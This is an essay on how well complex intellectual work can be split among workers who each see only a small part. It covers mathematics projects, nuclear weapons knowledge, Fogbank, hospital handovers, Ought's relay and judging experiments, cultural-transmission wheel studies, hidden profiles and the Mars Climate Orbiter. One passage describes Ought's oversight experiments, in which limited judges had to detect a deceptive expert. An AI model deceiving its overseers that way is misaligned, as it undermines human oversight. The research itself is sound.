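Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, report that more than fifty contributors had settled all the implications between 4,694 laws by 14 April 2025. A single magma that obeys k of the laws and breaks the rest disproves k(4,694 − k) implications at once, so one that obeys 100 laws disproves 459,400. A set of 524 small magmas disproved 96 per cent of the false implications, and proving 10,657 implications directly was enough to establish all the true ones. About two dozen false implications needed delicate constructions of their own. The hardest took several months and over 4,000 lines of Lean.

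The organisers couldn't draw up a blueprint in advance because they did not know the proofs, but the problem already consisted of separate questions whose answers Lean could check. Contributors could apply one technique to a few implications without understanding anyone else's work. Tao did not need to know the answers, but he had to recognise that the problem would divide well, which was part of the reason for choosing it.

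Some people still needed a wider view. Bolan and colleagues compare the project's maintainers to the senior scientists in a large experiment, who have to understand the big picture and a reasonable amount of the detail. The project had too few maintainers at the start and made some poor choices as a result. For example, contributors developed a theory of "free magmas" before realising that Lean's library already had one, and by then rewriting the code did not seem worthwhile. The researchers also suspect that by using automated provers early they missed some human-readable proofs that were more interesting.

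### When everyone could see everything

The first Polymath project worked very differently, because everyone could read every idea and build on it immediately. In early 2009 Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for a new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem. Roughly, the theorem says that someone who fills a fixed fraction of the cells on a noughts-and-crosses board must complete a line if the board has enough dimensions. Gowers hoped that no single participant would have to think very hard, which sounds a lot like factored cognition. In a little over five weeks, 27 people wrote about 800 substantive comments and found a proof.

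Those comments totaled about 170,000 words. At 250 words a minute, reading them would take more than eleven hours, which is all the time available to 68 workers with ten minutes each. People also had to review the contributions and fit them together, and Bolan and colleagues note that this would not have been practical for over twenty million statements.

The two projects are weak evidence about which method is better, because their problems were so different. Polymath's participants were looking for one argument, and a remark about one idea could change what was worth trying next. Open discussion seems well suited to that stage, when nobody yet knows what the separate pieces should be.

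### When the old division hides the change

In 1990, Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark described a serious danger of modules. They studied firms that made photolithographic aligners, machines that line up a patterned mask with a silicon wafer so that light can print a circuit on it. Each time a new generation of aligners appeared, a different firm took the lead, even though the new machines used mostly familiar parts. The main change was in how the parts worked together, a kind of change they called architectural innovation.

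Kasper Instruments was one of the firms that fell behind. Early aligners pressed the mask against the wafer, which could damage both, while later ones kept a tiny gap between them. Kasper offered a machine with a gap, but it was not accurate enough, and when customers complained, Kasper's engineers blamed the customers' own processes. When Canon brought out a better machine, Kasper's engineers examined it and decided it was a copy of theirs. They recognised the parts but missed how Canon had changed the way they worked together.

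Henderson and Clark argued that a firm organizes itself around its product, with a group for each part, and that the groups learn to tell each other only what the existing design requires. This is efficient until the design changes, when no group looks for the information that now matters. Their evidence comes from a single small industry, and the firms that lost may have had other weaknesses. Still, the explanation applies even more strongly to bounded workers, because they see only what the planner thought to include, while Kasper's engineers could have asked another group questions.

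Lean protects against part of this problem. When Commelin's group needed a more general definition of Ext, Lean could identify every proof that the change had broken. Kasper's engineers, by contrast, had only complaints, which they could explain away. But Lean finds conflicts only with requirements that someone has written down, and it doesn't detect when a completely different set of lemmas would work better.

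### Whether understanding comes before the division

In all these projects, someone understood a good deal before the work could be split up, though how much they needed to understand varied widely. Tao knew the whole proof of the Freiman-Ruzsa conjecture, Scholze had a proof he could barely hold in his mind, and in the Equational Theories Project nobody knew most of the answers. Each time, the planners needed to understand enough to state the pieces and say how they would fit together. This supports the claim that most workers can do without a full view, but not the stronger claim that everyone can.

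But the first division doesn't have to be right. The Liquid Tensor group adjusted its statements before anyone spent months proving them, and its planners understood the proof better as they went. A tree of bounded workers could also propose a division, see which pieces fail and try again. This should work well if failures show up early and clearly, as when someone finds that a lemma is false. It would work badly for a machine like Kasper's, where every part may look fine and the fault lies in how the parts fit together.

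Most of these projects are also easier tests than the problems people most want to solve. Commelin said that his talk was mainly about checking and understanding proofs, though parts of it also applied to finding them. Checking a known proof leaves the planner much less to discover than finding a new one. Tao could choose a question that divided neatly into millions of pieces. Someone planning a transit system can't choose the problem that way, and may learn where to divide it only after working on the whole for a long time.

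## How much tacit knowledge can be recovered with effort

When people who have worked on a problem for years retire, their successors inherit documents, equipment and perhaps a way to contact them. If successors can always work out the rest, a handover only takes extra time and money, and cheap AI labour might make up for that. Extra labour will not help if some of the knowledge is gone for good. The best evidence comes from nuclear weapons programmes, because some governments badly wanted their rivals' knowledge and others have had to preserve their own for decades without testing a weapon.

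### Copying the bomb

In 1995 Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, asked whether the world could lose the ability to build nuclear weapons. Their article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on unclassified interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories. The designers said they relied on "judgment", which included a feel for when to trust their computer programs. A newcomer with a good physics background took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and failed, because it was "too dynamic".

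Many of these designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a motive to say that nothing could replace experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this and look for further evidence in how other countries acquired nuclear weapons.

The Soviet Union had a detailed description of an American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviets. Copying the bomb still took four years, slightly longer than developing the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the design team, at first asked for 70 people and had to explain why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work. Britain also tried to copy the American bomb, with help from scientists who had worked on it at Los Alamos, and took five years.

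The dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because both countries had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. Khariton's remark about the experiments is stronger evidence. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had access to the first laboratory's documents, yet its first two tests failed in 1953 and it did not succeed until 1955. But Livermore had deliberately tried something new, so its failures don't show that the documents were inadequate for copying. The first tests of the foreign programmes also all seem to have worked, which MacKenzie and Spinardi admit counts against a strong version of their view.

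Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), uses much the same history to draw the more moderate conclusion that a programme without the relevant tacit knowledge will probably not stop, but will fail more often early on, cost more and take longer.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's boldest claim is that nuclear weapons could be partly "uninvented". If nobody designed or built one for about two generations, the physics textbooks would survive but the skills would die with the people who had them. In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they say that recovering those skills would take a process of learning like the original invention. This is still a claim about how much effort recovery would take, not whether it is possible. They mention archaeologists who believe they have relearned how to make Stone Age flint tools without a teacher,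 although no one can check whether their technique matches the original. Their argument does rule out the assumption that doing something a second time must take much less effort than doing it the first time.

They also give reasons why it would often take less effort. Later workers know that the task is possible, and may know which of several approaches succeeded. This knowledge is also the easiest to hand over, since it fits in even the shortest brief. Other industries may also preserve related skills. Dennis points out that many American physicists of the 1930s had built radios as a hobby and so already knew how to solder, find faults and read circuit diagrams. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament last, alongside changes to materials, institutions and what the weapons mean to people.

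### Training designers without tests

After the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, the laboratories still had experienced people but could no longer check their judgment with a nuclear test.

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought this could lead to an accidental loss of knowledge, and they had a precedent. During a three-year pause in testing that began in 1958, designers relied more on their computer programs. One recalled that people started to believe their calculations, and that the young ones "really believe them if the old timers have left". When testing resumed, an underground test showed that the designers had severely underestimated how ageing affected some weapons.

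*TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), by an anthropologist who spent six years at Los Alamos, replies to MacKenzie and Spinardi. It describes the weapons programmes as "remarkably healthy" nearly fifteen years after the last test, even though many of the most experienced designers had left. It argues that a community's shared identity and sense of purpose help preserve its knowledge, and that studies of tacit skill tend to miss this. Yet some Los Alamos staff joked that they were dinosaurs, and one senior engineer worried that younger colleagues might be unable to carry out a test if asked.

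Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who began studying Livermore in 1987, found that young designers had also served their apprenticeship through nuclear tests. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, he writes that the laboratory has since found new forms of apprenticeship, based on simulations and on experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Designers told him they had great confidence in the weapons because the experiments and computer programs gave consistent results and the designers largely agreed with each other. But a retired designer had told him that an inexperienced designer with a computer program is like a drunk driver, wrongly confident in their own judgment.

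Both anthropologists show that a laboratory can go on training people and reaching agreement without tests, but neither can show that the new designers' judgment is as good as their predecessors', and perhaps nobody can. The nearest thing to a check is Livermore's laser, the National Ignition Facility, where experiments can contradict the programs and so show scientists that they have more to learn. Gusterson notes that the government complained in 2012 that the facility's shots were producing less energy than the programs had predicted. The facility did not get more energy out of its target than the laser put in until December 2022, about ten years later than its former director had forecast.

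Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer, wanted to rely less on judgment, so he proposed replacing old weapons with identical copies of designs that had already passed their tests. This avoids the question of whether a change matters, but only if people can tell that the copy is identical.

### The Fogbank problem

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American warheads. The United States made it in the 1980s and decided in the early 1990s to dismantle the plant. By 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the warheads, needed more Fogbank to refurbish the W76 warhead.

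The agency knew this would be hard. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, the agency planned to open a new plant early, practise in a small pilot plant in the meantime, and consider an alternative material. But the new plant opened about a year late, and the agency used the pilot plant less than planned. It also dropped the alternative material because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. Yet in a review of an earlier warhead programme, it had warned staff not to assume they could make something again just because they had made it before.

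In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with the final batches. Its emergency effort, "Code Blue", failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, of which $22 million went to solving the production problems, $23 million to developing an alternative after all, and $24 million to keeping an idle assembly plant ready.

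People disputed whether any knowledge had been lost. GAO said that the agency had kept few records and that almost all the expert staff had gone. In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied having lost the recipe but conceded that the retirements had made the work harder. The Center read the audit as evidence that bad planning had done at least as much harm as the lack of trained staff.

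The account from Los Alamos seems to support both sides in part. *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), an article in the laboratory's own journal, traces the trouble to an impurity in one of the original ingredients. The material did not come out right without it, but the original makers had not known this. Their records set an upper limit on the impurity, as for any contaminant, but no lower limit. The new supplies were cleaner, so the new workers could stay within the written limits and still get a bad product.

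Collins calls this unrecognized knowledge, which experts use without knowing that it matters. The original makers would not have included it in a longer brief, and interviewing them would probably not have brought it out. Working beside them often passes on such knowledge through imitation, but here it would have helped only if the newcomers had used the same supplies.

The laboratories recovered the knowledge anyway, because they could examine what they had made and see that it was wrong. The agency reported that it had successfully produced Fogbank since spring 2008, and that the new material was at least as good as the old. The second group also understood the process better than the first, because they knew that the impurity mattered and could write this down.

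### Handovers between doctors

Hospitals lose a much more ordinary kind of knowledge every day. A doctor going off duty knows which patient is getting worse and which test result is due, and could tell the next doctor all of it. In Collins's later terms, this is relational knowledge. The doctor who has it is still there, so better communication should recover most of it.

Amy Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested this in nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada. They trained junior doctors to hand over each patient in a fixed order, which the name I-PASS summarises:

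- **I**llness severity
- **P**atient summary
- **A**ction list
- **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans (what might go wrong, and what to do then)
- **S**ynthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back and asks questions

The researchers compared six months before the change with six months after it, covering 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Spoken handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient in both periods, so longer handovers do not explain the improvement.

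Nobody assigned hospitals to the programme at random, and some may have been getting safer already. However, harm that doctors could not have prevented hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the later patients were less ill. The programme also included training, observation and a publicity campaign, so the fixed order may not account for all of the improvement. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. Starmer and colleagues (2023) later extended the programme to 32 hospitals and a wider range of specialties, and found that reported harm connected with handovers fell by 47 per cent. Their study also had no randomised comparison, and it relied on doctors to report harm.

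A structured handover thus seems to recover a useful amount of knowledge with very little effort. About three-quarters of the errors in the 2014 study remained, but many of them probably had nothing to do with handovers. The last step, in which the doctor taking over repeats the plan back, may be especially relevant to bounded workers because it gives the colleague who is leaving a chance to notice a misunderstanding. A written brief can't provide that chance once its author has gone.

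Handing over less often also reduces the loss of knowledge. A patient who stays for three days changes doctors about three times if shifts last 24 hours and about six times if they last 12. But longer shifts tire doctors. Christopher Landrigan and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned first-year doctors in intensive care units to different schedules, and those who worked shifts of 24 hours or more made 36 per cent more serious errors than those who did not.

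Larger trials have not settled which matters more. One trial randomly assigned 117 American surgical training programmes to either standard limits on working hours or flexible rules that allowed longer shifts. Death or serious complications followed about 9 per cent of operations in both groups. In another trial, of 63 programmes for hospital physicians, flexible rules did not lead to meaningfully more deaths. In 2020 Landrigan and colleagues reported the opposite of their earlier result. In six children's intensive care units, doctors made 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days when shifts lasted at most 16 hours, compared with 79 when they lasted 24 hours or more.

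Patient load, rather than the extra handovers, may explain the difference. Doctors on shorter shifts looked after an average of 8.8 patients each, compared with 6.7 for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this. The trials suggest that a few more handovers a day are not disastrous when the doctors have the same training, can ask questions and will usually see the same patients again. They provide little guidance on ten-minute workers, who would hand over a three-day problem 432 times.

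### Novices in the laboratory

A chatbot might substitute for an experienced colleague. A novice who gets stuck can ask it anything at any hour, and it was trained on far more protocols than any laboratory technician has read.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help novices do laboratory work. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biological procedures, using either the internet alone or the internet and several language models. About 5 per cent of those with language models completed the core series, compared with nearly 7 per cent of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The combined results of the separate tasks suggested that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were compatible with anything from a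 modest reduction to more than a doubling.

So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The best models of late 2026 are also much stronger than those tested. Still, the sapphire measurements give reason to expect this result. A chatbot that cannot see the bench depends on the novice to describe what is going wrong, and a novice often doesn't know which details to mention. A model that could watch the work through a camera would be more like a visiting expert than a manual, because it would have a better chance of spotting those details.

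Sometimes engineers can remove the need for the skill instead. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a standard way of copying DNA. At first a laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Now laboratories buy a machine, and a newcomer only has to learn to operate it. But someone with the skill, or a good understanding of it, had to help build the machine.

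### When recovery is possible

The easiest way to recover missing knowledge is to ask an experienced person who knows what matters or can recognise a mistake on seeing it. Recognising mistakes is often enough. Naur's original compiler team had not foreseen what group B would misunderstand, but could correct the mistakes as soon as they saw group B's proposals.

Even with nobody to ask, people can find what is missing if they have a quick and reliable test. Suppose that a new process differs from an old one in 20 known ways, that exactly one of them is causing the trouble, and that each trial takes a week. Changing one thing back at a time could take 20 weeks. Changing back half of the remaining possible causes each time takes at most five weeks, because 2^5 is more than 20. If the trouble comes only from two differences in combination, there are 190 possible pairs. A group of workers who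 each see only a part could easily do any of these searches if they kept good records, and cheap AI labour would help a great deal.

The search fails if the real cause is not on the list. With Fogbank, someone had to suspect that a purer ingredient could be worse, and the written limits gave no reason to suspect it. When a test keeps failing, people at least know to look beyond the list. Weapons designers had no failed tests to alert them during the pause in testing, so they did not know there was anything to look for.

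Knowledge is therefore most at risk of permanent loss when the people who had it are gone and its absence has no visible effect. If the first in a chain of workers designing a transit system knew that passengers change trains at a certain station but never wrote it down, the later workers could go years without noticing the gap. They could rediscover the fact by surveying passengers, but only if one of them thought to ask before the station closed.

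## Experiments with people who each see a short piece of the work

Ought wanted to know how much people could do with no memory of the earlier work and no colleague to ask about it. It gave each volunteer a few minutes to work on part of a problem and let the volunteers communicate only in writing.

### Programming in relay

From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran Ought's relay experiment with problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. There are over 190 million, so it helps to find a shortcut before writing any code. Let w(n, k) be the number of ways to write n as a sum of numbers no larger than k. Each sum either leaves out k or uses it at least once, so

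w(n, k) = w(n, k − 1) + w(n − k, k).

Someone who finds this formula can hand it to any programmer, who can code it without knowing how the first person found it.

The first player in each relay received only the problem. They had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. Then a new player, who had seen none of the earlier work, took over both. The relay ended when someone found the right answer, which the website could confirm at once. Goldhaber estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

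The 103 volunteers began 40 problems, 25 of which had chains of more than five people, and solved four in a total of 48 hours of work. Ought's progress report at the time gave slightly lower totals of 98 people and 47 hours, and counted 281 turns. Each problem received an average of seven turns, or 70 minutes, which might not have been enough for one person to finish the harder ones. The low number of solutions therefore partly reflects how many problems the players were divided among.

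Some chains came close to a solution. Seven people made good progress on a problem called "Empty Chairs". The answer to another problem was off by only one hundred-millionth after 13 attempts.

The longest chain, of 41 players, worked on "Pandigital Step Numbers". In a step number, each digit differs from the next by one, as in 45656. A pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9. The problem asks how many numbers below 10^40 are both. There are far too many to list, but a program can build numbers digit by digit and use ten true-or-false flags to record which digits have appeared. One line of the relay's code set the flag for the first digit to false when it should have been true. Nobody had corrected it by the end of the last turn, after nearly seven hours of total work, and it probably contributed to the chain's failure.

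A small test might have exposed the mistake. Only one ten-digit number qualifies, 9876543210, and a program that doesn't record the first 9 would presumably miss it. But to think of that test, a player has to understand the problem and suspect the code. One participant later said that finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the program, which is hard to do in ten minutes with up to forty people's work to read.

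The same participant found other tasks much easier. One problem needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a player could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Programmers already know what a prime is, and they can try the test on 97, which is prime, and 91, which is 7 × 13. In Parnas's terms, the test is a module. Someone had to realise that the problem needed a primality test, but whoever wrote it did not have to know why. The participant sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step, and in a few cases reading it took the whole turn.

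### Disagreement about the relay

Wentworth, who thinks people are generally bad at splitting up thinking work, was not surprised by the result. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless and that people kept repeating each other's work. The participant said that eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in one turn. If that is right, even the four solved problems were not successes for divided work. But the account is second-hand, and Wentworth remembered the turns as about five minutes long. It also doesn't fit what happened on a problem called "Prize Strings", where players built quickly on each other's work and had the answer after three turns.

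Shah had predicted something similar before anyone played. Buck Shlegeris, who invented the game, had explained it with a puzzle that asks for the smallest cube whose digits can form exactly five cubes. For example, the digits of 41,063,625, which is 345³, can be rearranged to form two other cubes. Shlegeris was fairly confident that he could solve the puzzle alone in five hours. Shah expected a relay to take more than 50 times as long, or over 250 hours and 1,500 players. He doubted it would ever finish unless one player could solve the puzzle in a single turn, though he admitted that players might develop cleverer strategies than he could imagine. He was more hopeful about 45-minute problems, which Shlegeris wanted to try first, but thought the fifth player might well see the answer and ignore the first four players' work.

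Puzzles like this suit a lone solver because much of the difficulty lies in one idea, which here is to sort each cube's digits. All three cubes in the example become 01234566, so a program only has to look for five cubes that match when sorted. Someone who thinks of this can finish in a few minutes, and pages of notes on other approaches may not help anyone think of it. If single players did solve most of the relay's problems, the choice of puzzles may explain it as much as the difficulty of handing over work does.

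Goldhaber and Owain Evans, who wrote up the experiment, drew a much more cautious conclusion than Wentworth. They said that a relay of inexperienced players was probably less efficient than one person, and that players might improve with practice. They could not be sure that the relay was less efficient, because they had not rigorously compared it with people working alone. Goldhaber later said it was unclear whether the trouble came from the problems, the teams or the software. A better test would assign problems at random to relays and to individuals, allow both the same total time, and let the relay teams practise first. It would also vary the length of the turns, since Shah thought half an hour each would work considerably better. The experiment is fairly good evidence that untrained strangers waste a lot of time working this way, but it provides little evidence about what a trained team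 could do.

### Trees of questions and judges

Ought also tried the tree of workspaces from its 2018 talk. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people from OpenAI and similar organisations mostly answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. They usually had 90 seconds per workspace. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours. The groups solved only a few, partly because the sessions ended after an hour. Ought was confident that they could answer such questions reliably with more practice and time, and judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also noticed that the time limit made people frantic, and became more interested in limiting how much each person could read and write.

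Ought changed direction in 2019 because breaking up any interesting task required extremely large trees, according to *What we do and why* (2019). Its researchers instead asked whether people with a limited view could judge answers that experts had already produced. A judge who could read at most 650 characters had to choose between two answers to a question about a music review. Both answers came from people who could read the whole review, but one was trying to deceive the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and for each question a new judge had to decide which expert's reply to believe. These trees also grew too large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a decision.

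Ought hoped that good ways of questioning the experts would emerge as people played. They didn't, and Ought came to think that a few people needed to spend concentrated time on the problem, "not intermittent time here and there". This is modest evidence that a tree of workers won't find a good way to divide a problem through many short looks at it. But Ought's own staff also found the problem difficult, so concentrated time may not be enough.

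The next experiment was simpler. Ought (2020) asked an expert to read a film review by Roger Ebert, make a true or false claim about it, and support the claim with smaller claims and quotations. Another expert picked quotations that counted against the claim. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold, and the researchers accepted a claim only if every step passed. Judges who saw a claim with no argument could not tell whether it was true. With the fullest arguments, the procedure classified 34 of 49 claims correctly. It accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

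The researchers chose the passing mark after seeing the judgments, so these figures are probably flattering. Three other settings they tried gave between 55 and 67 per cent correct, compared with 69 per cent for the best. Requiring every step to pass also makes it easy to reject a true claim. The fullest arguments had about four steps on average, and if judges correctly pass each sound step nine times in ten, independently, a true claim survives with probability

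0.9^4 ≈ 0.66.

Other errors arose because the evidence was spread across the whole review. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The review called them "kids" and "brats", which could easily mean teenagers, but other passages showed that they were older, and one was a college graduate. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full text, then in such cases

P(S | q) > 0.6 but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

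A 200-character quotation that corrected the wrong impression was hard to find. None of the missing knowledge was tacit, since the review was in plain English, but a judge needed to read much more of it. Ought expected larger trees to help, but had not yet shown that they would.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

A chain of people can make progress even if none of them understands the problem. In an experiment published in 2019, Maxime Derex and three colleagues asked French students to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could go in any of 12 positions, so there were 12^4 = 20,736 possible arrangements. Each student tried five. The next student in the chain could see the last two of these and how fast the wheel had gone with each. Students' pay depended partly on how well their successor did.

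The researchers ran 14 chains of five students. On the last attempt, the wheels of the first students in each chain averaged 123.6 metres per hour and those of the fifth students averaged 145.7, compared with a maximum of about 154. Afterwards, the researchers showed each student ten pairs of wheels and asked which of each pair would be faster. The first students averaged 4.6 correct answers and the fifth about 4.5, so the students' understanding had not improved even though their wheels were considerably faster.

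The wheel's speed depends on its inertia and the position of its centre of mass. Placing the weights close to the axle reduces the inertia, so the wheel turns more easily. The wheel also gets a better start when its centre of mass is high and towards the downhill side. But moving weights outwards to improve the start increases the inertia, so the best wheel is a compromise.

In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a theory of up to 340 characters for the next. The wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 got one about inertia only, 17 about the centre of mass only, six about both, and 18 about neither. Students who inherited an inertia theory mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better on questions about inertia but worse on questions about the centre of mass, probably because they had seen few unbalanced wheels. These effects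 cancelled out in a task with two factors, but Derex and colleagues warn that with many factors, learning more about one is unlikely to make up for learning less about all the others. A confident statement in a brief can therefore do harm even when it is true, if it leads workers to learn less about the factors it leaves out.

The wheel task suits bounded workers very well. Each attempt gives a speed in about half a minute, and a student can copy a fast wheel without knowing why it is fast. Suppose that students chose arrangements completely at random. The chance that one student's five attempts include one of the fastest 5 per cent of arrangements is

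1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23,

while for a chain's 25 attempts it is

1 − 0.95^25 ≈ 0.72.

As long as the students keep passing on the best arrangement so far, the chain benefits from all 25 attempts.

Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning*, tested this more directly with 900 people. In some chains, people adjusted four sliders whose settings had randomly assigned payoffs, so reasoning about causes could not help. The average payoff still rose by about 1.3 pence from one person to the next. In other chains, the payoffs followed the physics of the wheel, though nobody told the participants so. These people earned about 11 pence more, partly because they happened to start with balanced settings, which did well in that task. In a second experiment without this head start, the difference was about 4 pence and came mainly from the first three people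 in each chain. Being able to reason about causes therefore helped people find good settings sooner, but chains could improve without it.

Other researchers have disputed whether understanding stays flat. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (2022) reports an experiment in which people improved a physical system after receiving only partial or degraded information, and their understanding of it also increased. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated the wheel task with 90 people in 18 chains. The wheels got faster, and the written theories got better over the first four people in each chain, but scores on the ten pairs had no clear relationship with speed. Högberg and colleagues argue that the original test was flawed because it asked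 people to compare wheels when they had practised building them. This criticism seems reasonable, but each person could copy the previous theory and add to it, so the theories may have improved more than anyone's understanding did.

Explanations also don't always narrow the search. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews experiments in which chains of people made things such as paper aeroplanes, hand-axes and baskets, and reports that improvement is more likely when people can teach or use language. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* replies to the wheel result by pointing out that understanding becomes more valuable when the task changes. If someone made one of the weights heavier, a student who knew only the best arrangement might have to start the search again, while one who knew about the centre of mass could make a good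 guess. Someone designing a transit system has a further problem, because they don't get feedback like a speed reading half a minute after each decision.

### Hidden profiles

In the wheel task, one student's results were enough for the next to work with. A group can also fail because each member has a different part of the evidence. To study this, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus designed a task in 1985 in which each group member's facts about several options favoured the wrong option, while all the facts together favoured the right one. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

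Suppose three planners have to choose between a harbour route and a hill route for a new tram line. Six points favour the harbour route (1 to 6) and four favour the hill route (A to D). All ten matter equally.

| | For the harbour route | For the hill route |
|---|---|---|
| First planner knows | 1, 2 | A, B, C, D |
| Second planner knows | 3, 4 | A, B, C, D |
| Third planner knows | 5, 6 | A, B, C, D |
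| All three together know | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | A, B, C, D |

Each planner sees the same four points for the hill and a different two for the harbour, so they all vote for the hill, even though the harbour is better by six points to four. Adding up their scores also favours the hill, by twelve points to six, because it counts each of the hill's points three times. To see that the harbour is better, the planners have to tell each other the individual points.

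Talking may not be enough, because facts that everyone knows have more chances to come up. If each planner mentions any given fact with probability p, independently of the others, a fact that n planners know comes up with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.3, a point that only one planner knows comes up 30 per cent of the time, and one that all three know comes up about 66 per cent of the time. On average the planners will hear 1.8 points for the harbour and 2.6 for the hill, so an honest discussion will tend to confirm their mistake.

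Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When everyone had all the facts, 83 per cent of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the facts to create a hidden profile, only 18 per cent did. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy Lauretta McLeod combined 65 studies of such tasks, covering 3,189 groups. They found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members had all the information. Groups also spent much more of their discussion on facts that everyone already knew. Whether groups communicated by computer or met in person made no clear difference, which suggests that writing is not the main problem. Researchers have since given similar tasks to groups of language models.

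Part of the difficulty in these experiments comes from people having opinions before they talk. Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found in 2003 that even individuals who later received all the facts often stuck with the option their first facts had favoured. A coordinator who starts without an opinion might do better, especially if they ask each planner for a list of facts instead of a recommendation. In the tram example, the three lists would contain 18 entries, and removing the repeats would leave the ten separate points.

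This remedy works because each point counts on its own and each planner can tell that it matters. In the earlier transit example, though, the fact that passengers change trains at a particular station may seem minor until someone proposes closing that station. A worker asked to list the important facts could easily leave that one out.

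## Engineering disasters in which no one held the whole picture

In a large engineering project, important facts can stay for years with groups that rarely meet. When such a project fails badly enough, investigators interview the people involved, read their messages and drawings, and work out who knew what. Their reports show in unusual detail which information the groups shared and which they did not.

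### A file in the wrong units

NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999, as it was going into orbit around Mars. Engineers at Lockheed Martin in Denver ran the spacecraft, and navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California worked out where it was going.

The orbiter steadied itself with spinning flywheels. Sunlight pressing on its solar panel kept adding to their spin, so it regularly fired small thrusters to slow them down, and each firing pushed it very slightly off course. The navigators took the impulse of each firing (its force multiplied by its duration) from a file that ground software produced. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss of the orbiter to this file. The software gave the impulse in pound-force seconds, but the navigators' program read the numbers as newton-seconds. One pound-force is about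 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated every push by that factor.

The orbiter weighed 629 kg at launch. Suppose one firing had an impulse of 1 pound-force second, or 4.45 newton-seconds. Dividing by the mass gives the change in speed, so the navigators' error was

(4.45 − 1) / 629 ≈ 0.0055 metres per second.

Ignoring gravity, an error of that size adds up to about 47 km after 100 days. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, because the orbiter's panel stuck out on one side and engineers had dropped a plan to flip the spacecraft every day to even out the effect of sunlight. Nobody told the navigators about this decision.

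The two groups already had a written specification that correctly gave the file's unit as newton-seconds, so a clearer brief would not have helped. The people who wrote the software didn't follow the specification, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the whole chain from thruster data to predicted path.

Errors in the file's format kept the navigators from using it for the first four months, but within about a week of starting to use it in April 1999, they noticed that something was wrong with the numbers. They could not easily tell why, because they measured the orbiter's motion from the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which reveals only movement towards or away from Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly sideways. Three ways of calculating the path also disagreed, and the one that used only Doppler data consistently put the orbiter closer to Mars than the others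 did. The navigators raised their concerns informally and by e-mail instead of using the project's formal procedure for reporting anomalies.

The last course correction, on 15 September, aimed to bring the orbiter to 226 km above the surface at its closest. Over the following week the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 km. People discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the orbiter's path, but the team had not prepared one. Engineers thought the orbiter could survive at 80 km, but its closest approach was actually about 57 km.

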